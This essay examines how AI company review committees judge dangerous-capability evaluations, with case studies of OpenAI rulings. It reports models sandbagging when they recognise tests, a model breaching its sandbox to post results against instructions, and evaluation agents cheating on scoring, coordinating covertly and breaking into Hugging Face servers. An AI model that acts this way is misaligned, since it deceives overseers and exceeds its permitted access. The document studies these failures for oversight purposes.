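A second test helps if it fails for different reasons than the first. Passing two independent tests of the better kind would reduce the chance of danger from 30% to about 2%. But if the same team runs both with the same poor tools, a dangerous model that passes one will probably pass the other, so the second test adds very little. Reviewers therefore need to know both how many tests were run and whether they are likely to fail for the same reasons.

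Reviewers rarely know exactly how often a test detects a dangerous capability when a model has it. To measure this, testers need models that they already know to have the capability, and for a new danger there may not be any. Testers can instead compare elicitation methods and see whether the scores are still rising, but interpreting the results also requires an engineer.

### Models that recognise a test

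A model can also lower the catch rate by recognising a test and performing worse than it would in real use. Tests often contain clues, such as a suspiciously tidy task, a password in a convenient place, or a question that resembles a published benchmark. OpenAI uses the term sandbagging for a model's ability and tendency to perform significantly differently in evaluations than under real conditions.

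A model might learn to do this without planning to deceive anyone. If training rewards cautious answers to anything that looks like a safety test, the model might become cautious in tests but stay more helpful when the same request comes up in ordinary work. That would weaken the evidence about as much as deliberate deception. In the example above, if the model hid its ability in half of the cases that the better test would have caught, the catch rate would fall to 40%, and a pass would leave a 22% chance of danger. More tests of the same type wouldn't help much, because the model could recognise those too.

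When a model can tell that it is being tested, a low score becomes harder to rely on, because the model could pretend that it is unable to break into a browser, for example. A high score is still fairly strong evidence of an ability, since a model can't produce a working attack without being able to do so. The main exception is cheating, such as finding the answers or exploiting a flaw in the scoring, so testers need to rule that out first.

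It also affects tests of behaviour. In OpenAI's exercise with planted bait, Astra never went after the bait, which is reassuring only if the model would have treated real targets the same way. A reviewer would want to know whether Astra had recognised the bait.

METR tried to address this problem when it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. According to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of the model's written reasoning helped establish that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. The review also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI then answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading. This approach is useful, but it relies on the model's written reasoning being a fair guide to what the model is doing, and on the company answering fully. METR expected that extending the approach to more capable models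 would take considerable work, and Astra's reasoning has since proved harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

The more dangerous a model is on OpenAI's scale for loss of control, the less a reviewer can trust the tests that would place it there. At the lowest tier, a model can tell that it is being tested if someone prompts it to consider the question, and may subtly underperform when told to. At the middle tier, it can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods. At the top tier, monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out that the model is evading human control.

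### Biology: knowledge a company can hire

A committee may lack knowledge because the company hasn't hired the right people, because a government keeps the knowledge secret, or because nobody has it yet. Only the first gap is straightforward to fix. Biology is the clearest example of that gap, since universities and hospitals employ many people who understand viruses, though no single specialist is enough.

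The Virology Capabilities Test measures knowledge of laboratory methods and of how to fix failed experiments, using questions that virology experts wrote and reviewed. It excludes explicitly hazardous material, so it covers skills useful for both research and weapons, and a reviewer has to judge how much the excluded material matters. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), human experts answered just 21.1% of the text-only questions correctly.

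A model could score well above that figure and still be of little use to a terrorist. Virologists who do badly on the test run successful laboratories, because they can look things up, ask a colleague and repeat a failed experiment. Much of their skill is also manual. But the test measures advice that a novice working alone would struggle to get. A high score is therefore a reason to investigate further, and someone who has taught laboratory work is better placed than a machine-learning engineer to judge how much such advice would help a beginner.

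Beam's testers left out 172 of the 279 questions in their version because those questions required images. A laboratory worker often has to judge by eye whether cells look healthy, so the text-only score may reveal little about whether a model could help with that. A biologist would see why the images matter, and an engineer would check whether the released product accepts photographs, but they would have to talk to each other to realise that the test had skipped something important.

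Beam's testers also used the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which concentrates on pathogens that biosecurity experts chose for their potential use in weapons. Its topics include isolating viruses, altering their genes and growing tissue. The human score comes from experts who each answered only their own subset of the questions. If a model answers every question, comparing its score directly with theirs could mislead a committee, and a reviewer who saw only the two percentages would have no reason to suspect a problem.

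A controlled uplift study tests more directly whether a model meets a threshold. Researchers randomly assign novices to work with or without the model, give both groups the same tasks, and count how many people in each group succeed. In a laboratory trial, participants do the physical work with harmless materials, so the trial also tests manual skills that a written test leaves out. The result depends on who takes part, since students paid by the hour may give up sooner than a committed attacker would. A trial that lasts months may also end after the company has moved on to a stronger model.

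Small trials are easy to misread. Suppose that 10% of novices succeed without a model and 20% succeed with it. Researchers would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. With 50 in each group, they would miss it about seven times out of ten. A committee might then read "no significant uplift" as good news about a model that had doubled the number of successful attackers. To avoid that mistake, the committee needs a statistician, who need not know anything about viruses.

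Ziosi and colleagues found that AI companies often don't investigate uplift enough, and that evaluations with a representative number of human participants are uncommon. They point out that realistic studies are slow and expensive, and can create security risks of their own. A wealthy company can overcome most of these obstacles. If a frontier developer's review body has no virologist, biosecurity specialist or statistician to consult, that is mostly because of the company's own choices.

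### Nuclear weapons and cryptography: knowledge that states hold

Hiring experts doesn't work as well for nuclear weapons. OpenAI says that the development of these weapons "cannot be fully studied outside of a classified context". To find out whether a model gives useful help with a weapon design, testers have to know which answers are correct, and governments keep many of those answers secret. Without them, a tester could mistake a dangerous insight for an error, or treat a confident but wrong answer as dangerous.

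A company could recruit a former weapons scientist, but it could not treat that person as an ordinary committee member. The scientist might be able to warn that an answer was worrying but be forbidden by law to explain why. The other members would have to accept or ignore the warning without knowing the reasoning behind it. Even test questions could be sensitive, because good ones reveal which problems a bomb-maker needs to solve.

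OpenAI reasonably argues that the danger is limited because anyone building a nuclear weapon needs fissile material and specialised equipment, which a chatbot can't supply. The company lists nuclear and radiological threats as a research category, and it plans to respond to a dangerous capability by heightening safeguards in consultation with the US government. This may well be the right priority. But the claim that physical barriers limit the danger is part of a threat model, and reviewers without a security clearance can check it only against public information.

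Cryptography used to look different, because academics do much of the work in the open. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods.

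The public first heard about the findings from governments. Three days earlier, US agencies including the National Security Agency (NSA) had warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in current use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre then confirmed that the discovery was new and valid (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said the centre had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. He would not name the algorithms and referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA.

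The people known to have been in a position to judge the work were officials with access to secrets and the companies' researchers. Many academic cryptographers probably have the skill to check it but haven't seen it. Governments have knowledge that the academics lack, such as which sensitive systems depend on the affected algorithms and what hostile states may already have discovered. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the weakness, and an outsider has little basis for agreeing or disagreeing.

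Earlier findings were much easier to check. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two attacks that the company's researchers had found with the model Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other was an improved attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use.

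Even the HAWK and AES results needed different reviewers. A blog post on cryptography, *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), explains that almost anyone could verify the HAWK attack by running the code against a weaker version of the scheme and seeing whether it recovered the keys. The AES result was a subtle gain in speed, which would be hard to confirm by running a program. A computer can check a formal proof of such a claim, but a review committee may still need a cryptographer to confirm that the proof establishes the theorem that matters.

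Secrecy also limits the committee's ability to judge safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI are strengthening protections to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. To test those protections properly, someone has to try to get the model to rediscover the secret weaknesses. Reviewers who aren't allowed to know the weaknesses can't design that test or tell whether it succeeded. They can only ask whether someone with the right access has run it.

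### AI research: knowledge that nobody has yet

Reviewers judging a model's ability to do AI research can consult plenty of experts, many of them in the same building, but these experts don't yet know how to measure what the reviewers need to know. OpenAI rates a model High for self-improvement if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. A model reaches Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it helps the company make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

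Both routes to the Critical threshold are hard for a committee to use. To recognise a superhuman scientist, members would have to judge research better than their own. The speed measure is easier to understand, but OpenAI calls it a lagging indicator. By the time reviewers could confirm several months of very rapid progress, the company would already have built the more capable models that the threshold was meant to warn about.

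METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of ability in this area. It is the length of task that a model can complete in 50% of attempts, measured by how long a skilled human would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that public models are quickly getting better at work relevant to AI research. The report's full title adds that capabilities are also "getting harder to measure".

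Part of the difficulty is practical, because METR needs people to do the tasks to find out how long they take. The essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates the cost for 50 new tasks of 32 hours each. Having two specialists attempt every task would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the cost of designing the tasks. If models keep improving quickly, a new set might not stay difficult for long.

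Reviewers can also misread the numbers they do have. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for the systems as tasks that take half an hour, but outside that range difficulty rose steadily with length. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases in length. A committee that treated every tenfold increase as the same amount of progress would misjudge how fast its models were improving.

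It is even less certain whether success on checkable tasks carries over to research, where it can take months to find out if an idea was any good. METR included some tasks that depend on judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This suggests that models still lacked some of the abilities a research scientist needs. But tasks like these rely on human judges, who will be less help if models surpass them.

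METR has also tried to measure directly how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It had far more access than an outsider normally gets, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain. The effect of AI tools is hard to isolate because a company's progress also depends on its computing power, staff and ideas, and there is no otherwise identical company doing the same research without the tools.

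Applying Anthropic's own threshold requires someone to separate those causes. The threshold is met when overall progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation of research could plausibly explain the difference. In a filing to investors, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was not part of the investigation, applied the threshold and concluded from the published version that Anthropic had probably crossed it already.

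Tests for some other dangers are at an even earlier stage. OpenAI is still developing a way to assess harmful manipulation, such as the use of models in campaigns to influence elections, and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. It may be right, but a committee that meets before release would then have very little to review. Appointing a psychologist or political scientist might improve the threat model, but the committee would still lack a test because nobody has invented one.

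## How good have the committees' capability judgements been?

OpenAI has published enough rulings and incident reports for outsiders to check some of its reviewers' judgements, and the record is mixed. As far as outside tests can show, the company was right about Astra's hacking ability. But its tests missed failures in a model built for long tasks. Staff also let a hacking evaluation continue after several warnings, and OpenAI's models then broke into another company.

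### Who sits on the committees

Outsiders know least about the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which does most of the detailed work. OpenAI does not name the group's members in the Preparedness Framework. In April 2025 a spokesperson told Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and politics, that the group's chair was Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at OpenAI for five years. The spokesperson also said that the group's leadership rotates in one-year terms. Agarwal had become chair about two months earlier, so a one-year term would have ended around February 2026, the month of a disputed ruling on the model GPT-5.3-Codex. When OpenAI defended that ruling, it cited the SAG's judgement without naming anyone in the group.

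The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is easier to assess. Its chair, Zico Kolter, studies AI safety and the robustness of machine-learning models (how well they withstand attempts to make them fail), according to OpenAI's August 2024 announcement of his appointment. This expertise is close to what a reviewer needs to judge whether safeguards will survive an attack. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who joined two months earlier, used to lead US Cyber Command. The other directors on the committee at the time included Adam D'Angelo, a co-founder of the website Quora, and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

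The committee originally had more members who knew OpenAI's tests first-hand. The committee that the board set up in May 2024 included five technical staff, among them the heads of preparedness, safety and alignment. Obsolete reported that those three had left the company or changed jobs by April 2025.

Paul Christiano has since brought back some of that knowledge. According to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, he led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later evaluated frontier models for the US government, including capabilities relevant to national security. He still advises the government's testing centre, but recuses himself there from model evaluations and from anything involving OpenAI.

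None of the SSC members OpenAI has named is a biologist, although Kolter told O'Brien that the committee had to address models' help with designing biological weapons, among other topics. The SAG may include biologists, and either body can consult them. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Warns New Models Pose ‘High’ Cybersecurity Risk* (2025), OpenAI also planned to bring in experienced cyber defenders through an advisory group called the Frontier Risk Council. This would add expertise in a field the SSC already covered well.

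At Anthropic, a single officer has much of the responsibility. In October 2024 the company made Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who trained as a physicist, its Responsible Scaling Officer. In April 2025 Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, a machine-learning researcher, was leading that company's AGI Safety Council. Both men would have to rely on specialists to judge a model's knowledge of virology or hacking.

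### GPT-5.3-Codex

Until early 2026, the SAG and OpenAI's leadership judged every model to be below the High threshold in cybersecurity. In the November 2025 safety report for one of them, *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max*, OpenAI predicted that its models would cross the threshold soon. Less than three months later, it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming agent, and treated it as High. The forecast was good, though OpenAI could not be certain that the new model had reached the threshold.

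OpenAI based this decision on three tests, which it describes in OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). Each test covers a skill that the company had found in past cyberattacks that did severe harm:

- **Finding and exploiting flaws.** The model solved professional-level puzzles from hacking competitions. These have scripted solutions and don't show whether a model could run a whole campaign.
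- **Consistency.** The model tried to break into real web applications, which are only a narrow part of what an attacker might target.
- **Attacking from start to finish.** The model attacked a simulated network, which had no defenders to interrupt it and was tidier than a real one.

Because of these limits, OpenAI considered passing all three tests necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass them all. Its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, had fallen short on consistency, but it scored 87% on the web applications, close to the newer model's 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the newer model had about three more successes in 102 attempts, a difference that could easily be luck. The SAG also considered other evidence. Still, if the newer model was too close to the threshold to rule out a High rating, the older one may have been too.

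The public dispute was over autonomy. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against a misaligned model that the Preparedness Framework calls for. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that a model with High cyber capability needs these safeguards only if it also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, a spokesperson told Nolan (2026) that the model had not shown this ability in proxy tests, and that internal experts, including the SAG, had confirmed the finding. But OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy.

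The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove its case, because an earlier, less capable model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. Nathan Calvin of Encode thought the framework was clearly worded and that OpenAI had not followed it. California's attorney general would not say whether the state was investigating.

OpenAI handled uncertainty in opposite ways in the same release. It treated the model as having High cyber capability without proof, but accepted the more convenient conclusion that the model lacked long-range autonomy, which it couldn't prove either. The SAG's members may have had good reasons, such as seeing the model lose its way on long tasks. If so, publishing those observations would have answered the complaint better than citing the group's expertise.

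Later events don't show whether the SAG was right about GPT-5.3-Codex. By July, other OpenAI models were working independently for days, but the one that did most of this work had been trained specifically to be persistent. At most, this shows that a finding of no long-range autonomy can go out of date within months.

### The long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes a clearer failure of the company's tests. OpenAI had built a model that could work on its own for very long periods, and had already used it to disprove a well-known conjecture in geometry. The company gave a limited number of staff access and monitored the model. It then saw types of misbehaviour that its evaluations had not caught, and paused access.

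In one case, the model had found a better way to train a small language model. The model had been told to post the results only on the company's internal messaging system, but the public benchmark it was working on asked for results on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to keep it off outside websites, and then posted the results publicly. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it and later used the method. Earlier models had given up when they met the same restriction.

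The company's evaluations suited models that stop when blocked. Many of its controls also checked each action separately, so a model could reach an outcome its users would never have approved through steps that each looked acceptable. Even a careful reviewer would have found nothing wrong in the test results, because the tests were too short to produce the problem.

OpenAI turned the failures into new evaluations, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. When it then replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity. That is encouraging, but a replay mostly tests whether safeguards catch failures the developer already knows about.

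OpenAI also reported no serious circumvention of its safeguards during closely monitored staff use since it had restored access several weeks earlier. On the day it published this report, its security staff found evidence that other OpenAI models, running in evaluations with fewer safeguards, had broken into Hugging Face.

### The Hugging Face incident

The models broke out during ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. To measure their full ability, OpenAI had turned off some safeguards and relied on the sandbox to contain the models. It expected each agent to work separately and without open access to the internet. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says it had balanced security against usefulness based on how it understood the threat at the time. But the sandbox depended on software with undiscovered flaws, and OpenAI was testing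 whether the models could find such flaws.

In May, agents began leaving messages for each other in a shared internal service, and some of them reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, agents looking for the answers to the evaluation ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem earlier.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
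|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage were still unaware of how significant this was |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to the evaluation and its improvised message board | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop |
| 5 July | The shared service had failed, and responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it | Staff took it offline and closed the known weaknesses, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
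| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual use of internal credentials | OpenAI stopped the evaluation and connected it to Hugging Face the next day |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, it could have responded faster to some of the early signals. The responders on 27 June knew about the message board, but eight days later it was not apparent to the leaders handling the outage. On-call staff and incident managers made these decisions, so the episode is better evidence about OpenAI's wider system for noticing danger than about the SAG.

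ExploitGym itself was also a poor test, partly because many of its tasks may have been impossible. Its creators had warned that some might be, and before the incident no OpenAI model had solved any of 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The models had learned in training to keep trying, and had sometimes earned rewards for getting around restrictions, so an unsolvable task gave them a reason to look for a way out.

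OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reveals that the scoring was also faulty. ExploitGym is supposed to check both that a model found the right answer and that it used the intended flaw to get it, but OpenAI's version checked only the answer. Most of the agents that went on attacking Hugging Face already had the right answers through cheating, but they believed the scoring would reject those answers. If nobody had noticed the cheating, a committee could have read the scores as proof of skill at tasks the models had never done.

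### Had those models already reached Critical?

Under the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected real-world systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. A finding of Critical would have triggered OpenAI's promise to halt development.

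After OpenAI disclosed the breach, several specialists thought that at least one of the models involved had met the criteria. Calvin told Nolan (2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …*) that the unreleased research model very much appeared to meet them. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, agreed on a plain reading, but pointed out that "all severity levels" might require a more serious flaw than any the models had used. OpenAI didn't say whether any model had met the criteria. It replied that it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers, under the SSC's oversight.

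The critics' case was strengthened a month later, when OpenAI wrote in the technical report that agents had shown they could get around security controls and "successfully attack hardened production environments". That description is very close to OpenAI's own definition of Critical.

A reasonable counterargument is that the framework covers what a single model can do, while this attack used many agents that shared their discoveries for days. Some used far more computation than OpenAI's products allow, and the agents also used passwords and keys that other people had left exposed online. One agent working alone might have failed. But anyone who can run one copy of a model can usually run many, so a threshold that leaves out teamwork will understate what an attacker could do.

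OpenAI never rated the research model Critical, since Astra was the first to receive that rating. The company stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. This was as strict as anything a Critical rating would have required, but it came 12 days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended.

### The Astra rating

Outsiders have checked OpenAI's rating of Astra more thoroughly than any of its other rulings in this period. The company based the rating on automated tests and on expert-led attacks against a browser and an operating system. Two outside organisations then compared Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* used several sets of hacking tests, including FrontierCyber, which involves real software and hardware. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security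 Institute, used a simulated company network called Zero Energy.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench, complete attacks | 27% | 59% |
| Zero Energy | No successes | 11 of 11 completed runs |

Irregular's results show a large improvement, but Astra solved none of the Elite challenges. It is hard to know how much that matters, because the difficulty labels may not reflect what is difficult for a model. Sol did slightly better on the Hard challenges than on the Easy ones.

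Zero Energy is a more direct test of the Critical threshold. The institute spent five months building the network with a security firm, SpecterOps, and planted no weakness for the models to find. The National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer version that OpenAI also rates Critical, broke in on all 12 attempts, with a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The models formed and tested hypotheses and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen before in its simulated networks. The institute concluded that the results supported OpenAI's rating of both models.

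The test had important limits. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the institute turned off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The test also covered only one network, so it can't show that the models could break into many well-protected systems. It is better evidence for the other way of reaching Critical, a start-to-finish attack on a hardened target. Sol's failure also somewhat supports OpenAI's decision to rate that model lower.

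The institute's specialists had misjudged the models too. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that they had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer". These specialists build hacking tests for a government and were still surprised by how fast the models were improving, so similar mistakes inside a company don't necessarily mean its reviewers are incompetent.

### Rulings that are harder to check

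Cybersecurity rulings are unusually easy to check, because a model either breaks into a system or doesn't. OpenAI's biology rulings are harder to check. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in biology, as it had the other models in the GPT-5 series, on mixed evidence. Every model it compared scored below the median of 42% for scientists with PhDs at fixing errors in published laboratory procedures, but all of them beat the median expert score of 22.1% on virology questions that included images.

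When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, it avoids a common mistake by counting a refusal to answer as a success, because the model may know the answer. This can matter a lot, since GPT-5.2-Thinking refused or deflected 30% of the questions in one biology test. But good scoring doesn't show whether the final ruling was correct. If OpenAI wrongly cleared a model, the mistake might stay hidden until someone used the model in an attack.

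Anthropic's judgements are hard to assess for a different reason: outside tests measure its models, but they can't show whether its reviewers judged those models correctly without a specific prediction from the reviewers to compare with the results. In April 2026, for example, the AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an earlier and easier simulated attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. Judging Google DeepMind's reviewers by an outside test would also require a specific prediction from them.

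Anthropic told investors that it might soon meet its threshold for AI research. This statement is closer to a ruling that can be checked. Ajeya Cotra thinks the company had probably crossed the threshold already, and if she is right, Anthropic's internal judgement was late.

### Bad tests and bad judgements

Better experts would have prevented only some of these mistakes. The evaluations of the long-running model were too short, and a model could raise its ExploitGym score by cheating. A more distinguished committee given the same results would probably have reached the same conclusions, unless one of its members had asked how the tests worked. The companies can fix such errors by spending more on test design and by letting reviewers see the tests before the results.

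The decision on 27 June was different, because the responders had the important facts. OpenAI has since written that people did not yet understand what the message board and the internet access meant for containment and alignment. In early July, staff closed the known weaknesses and revoked the agents' credentials. This would have been a sensible response to a human hacker, but it was not enough here because the intruder was the model under evaluation. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and the agents found another way onto the internet within a day. A security engineer could meet every professional standard and still miss that the incident was evidence about how the model behaves, which an alignment researcher might have recognised.

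More expertise would not have helped with the late-May observation either, since one team had noticed the problem but the people making decisions in July never learned how significant it was. The autonomy ruling on GPT-5.3-Codex is harder to classify. The lack of a definitive test was a measurement problem that nobody on the SAG could have fixed in time. But the SAG used its judgement in deciding that the model could go without the extra safeguards despite that problem, and it could have decided otherwise.

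### Why nobody can calculate an error rate

A handful of rulings is too few for a meaningful success rate, and companies choose which ones outsiders can examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July. The outside analysis runs to 91 pages, but that period begins after the decisions of May, June and early July that could have prevented the breach, so it is more useful for studying the models' behaviour than the staff's.

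OpenAI's own report covers those earlier weeks but reveals little about why people acted as they did. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critical review, objects that the report contains no reasoning from employees, so outsiders can't tell whether the on-call staff misunderstood the danger, lacked the authority to stop the evaluation or had too many alerts to handle. CyberScoop reports that fifteen state attorneys general asked the company for more details and that Alabama's issued a subpoena.

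Legal reporting rules may not fill the gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's rules might not cover the research model that did most of the hacking. Much of what the public knows has come out in other ways. Kolter refused in 2025 to say whether the SSC had ever held up a release, and the committee's two requests for delays became public only when he later testified in court. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reported that Anthropic and Meta disclosed rogue behaviour by their own AI systems only after OpenAI had admitted its incident.

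The missing cases probably bias the record in both directions, because a committee gets no public credit for quietly stopping a dangerous model and may never find out that it wrongly cleared one. OpenAI appears here more often than its competitors partly because it has published more about its failures, so simply counting known mistakes would penalise the companies that disclose the most.

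## Can people without the expertise judge those who have it?

A review committee rarely includes a virologist, a cryptographer and an evaluation engineer, so for most dangers its members must decide whether to believe someone who knows more than they do. Plato raised the problem in the *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. The philosopher Alvin Goldman gave it its best-known modern form in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), where he asked how a novice can justifiably choose between two experts who disagree, without first becoming an expert.

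Goldman defines an expert as someone who has many true beliefs about a subject and the skill to apply them to new questions. A novice has no opinions about the subject, or doesn't trust them enough to use them. Another philosopher, John Hardwig, had argued that a novice's trust in an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman thought this went too far, because a novice who can't follow an expert's reasons may still have grounds for thinking that they are good. He discussed five kinds of evidence a novice could use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of the experts' competence, their interests and biases, and their track records.

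### What a committee can learn about its evaluators

Most of an expert's argument consists of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth a novice can't check. But a novice can watch two experts argue. If one answers every objection and the other never manages to, that is some evidence that the first knows more, although a well-coached speaker can give the same impression. A review committee may lack even this evidence, because its company's evaluators can present a single agreed report. The members then have no dispute to watch unless someone has the job of opposing the evaluators.

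Appraisals by other experts include degrees and professional qualifications, which help a committee choose a virologist. These credentials help much less in choosing engineers who try to bring out a model's full abilities, because that field is too new to have an established qualification. The committee may have to rely instead on what the engineers' colleagues think of them.

Goldman cites a study of research reports on new cancer drugs to show how much interests can matter. Unfavourable conclusions appeared in 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofits, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A novice who hears from one expert of each kind knows which one to trust more. A committee whose witnesses all work for the company can't make that comparison, so it can discount everything they say but can't know by how much.

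Track records may be a novice's best evidence, because a statement that only experts can judge today may be easy for anyone to check later. Goldman gives the example of a solar eclipse. Few people can work out whether one will occur in Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see it. Predictions about hacking often become checkable in this way, but predictions about biological weapons mostly don't unless there is an attack.

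A committee could still build a track record for its evaluators with little effort by asking them, before each test, to write down the score they expect and how confident they are. After a year, a member with no technical training could check whether results the evaluators had called 90% likely had occurred about nine times in ten. Bad forecasts would be a reason to doubt the evaluators' other judgements, though good forecasts of test scores wouldn't prove that they understood terrorists.

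### Why a second signature may add nothing

A committee is likely to feel reassured when several specialists sign the same report. Goldman used Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to show when it should be. If the first expert has already given an opinion, the value of a second expert's agreement depends on this ratio:

chance that the second agrees when the first is right ÷ chance that the second agrees when the first is wrong

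If the two chances are equal, the ratio is 1 and the second opinion adds no evidence. The extreme case is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A second expert who agrees with the first 80% of the time, whether or not the first is right, also adds no evidence.

The table applies this to the earlier example of a model that has passed a good test but still has about a 9% chance of being dangerous. The first evaluator has cleared the model, and a second one now agrees. The agreement rates are invented.

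| What the second evaluator does | Agrees if the first is right | Agrees if the first is wrong | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs whatever the first one signs | 100% | 100% | About 9% |
| Signs most reports without checking them | 80% | 80% | About 9% |
| Reads the report critically | 95% | 60% | About 6% |
| Runs equally good tests with separate tools | 90% | 20% | About 2% |

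One signature from somebody who repeated the work is worth more than ten from people who only skimmed the report. Even without understanding virology, the committee can find out which kind it has by asking each signatory what they did, which tools they used, and what result would have made them refuse to sign.

John Pollock, another philosopher, suggested to Goldman that a novice who knows of no connection between two experts may treat them as independent until evidence shows otherwise. Goldman replied that people in the same field very often share influences. Within one company the connection is obvious, since the evaluators may share threat models, software and a manager. Other philosophers have defended followers, arguing that a person who chooses carefully whom to follow provides evidence by choosing. This is a fair point, and the formula accounts for it, because a careful follower would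 agree less often with a leader who was wrong.

A more damaging reply is that using these kinds of evidence also takes expertise. Someone who knows no biology may be unable to tell whether an answer meets an objection, or whether a degree covers the right subject. The novice would then have several questions they can't answer instead of one. This objection is strong against judging experts by their arguments but weaker against judging them by their track records and independence, because a lay member can find out whether a forecast came true or whether two teams used the same software. So the committee's trust needn't be blind, but it will rest mostly on facts about how the evaluators reached their conclusion.

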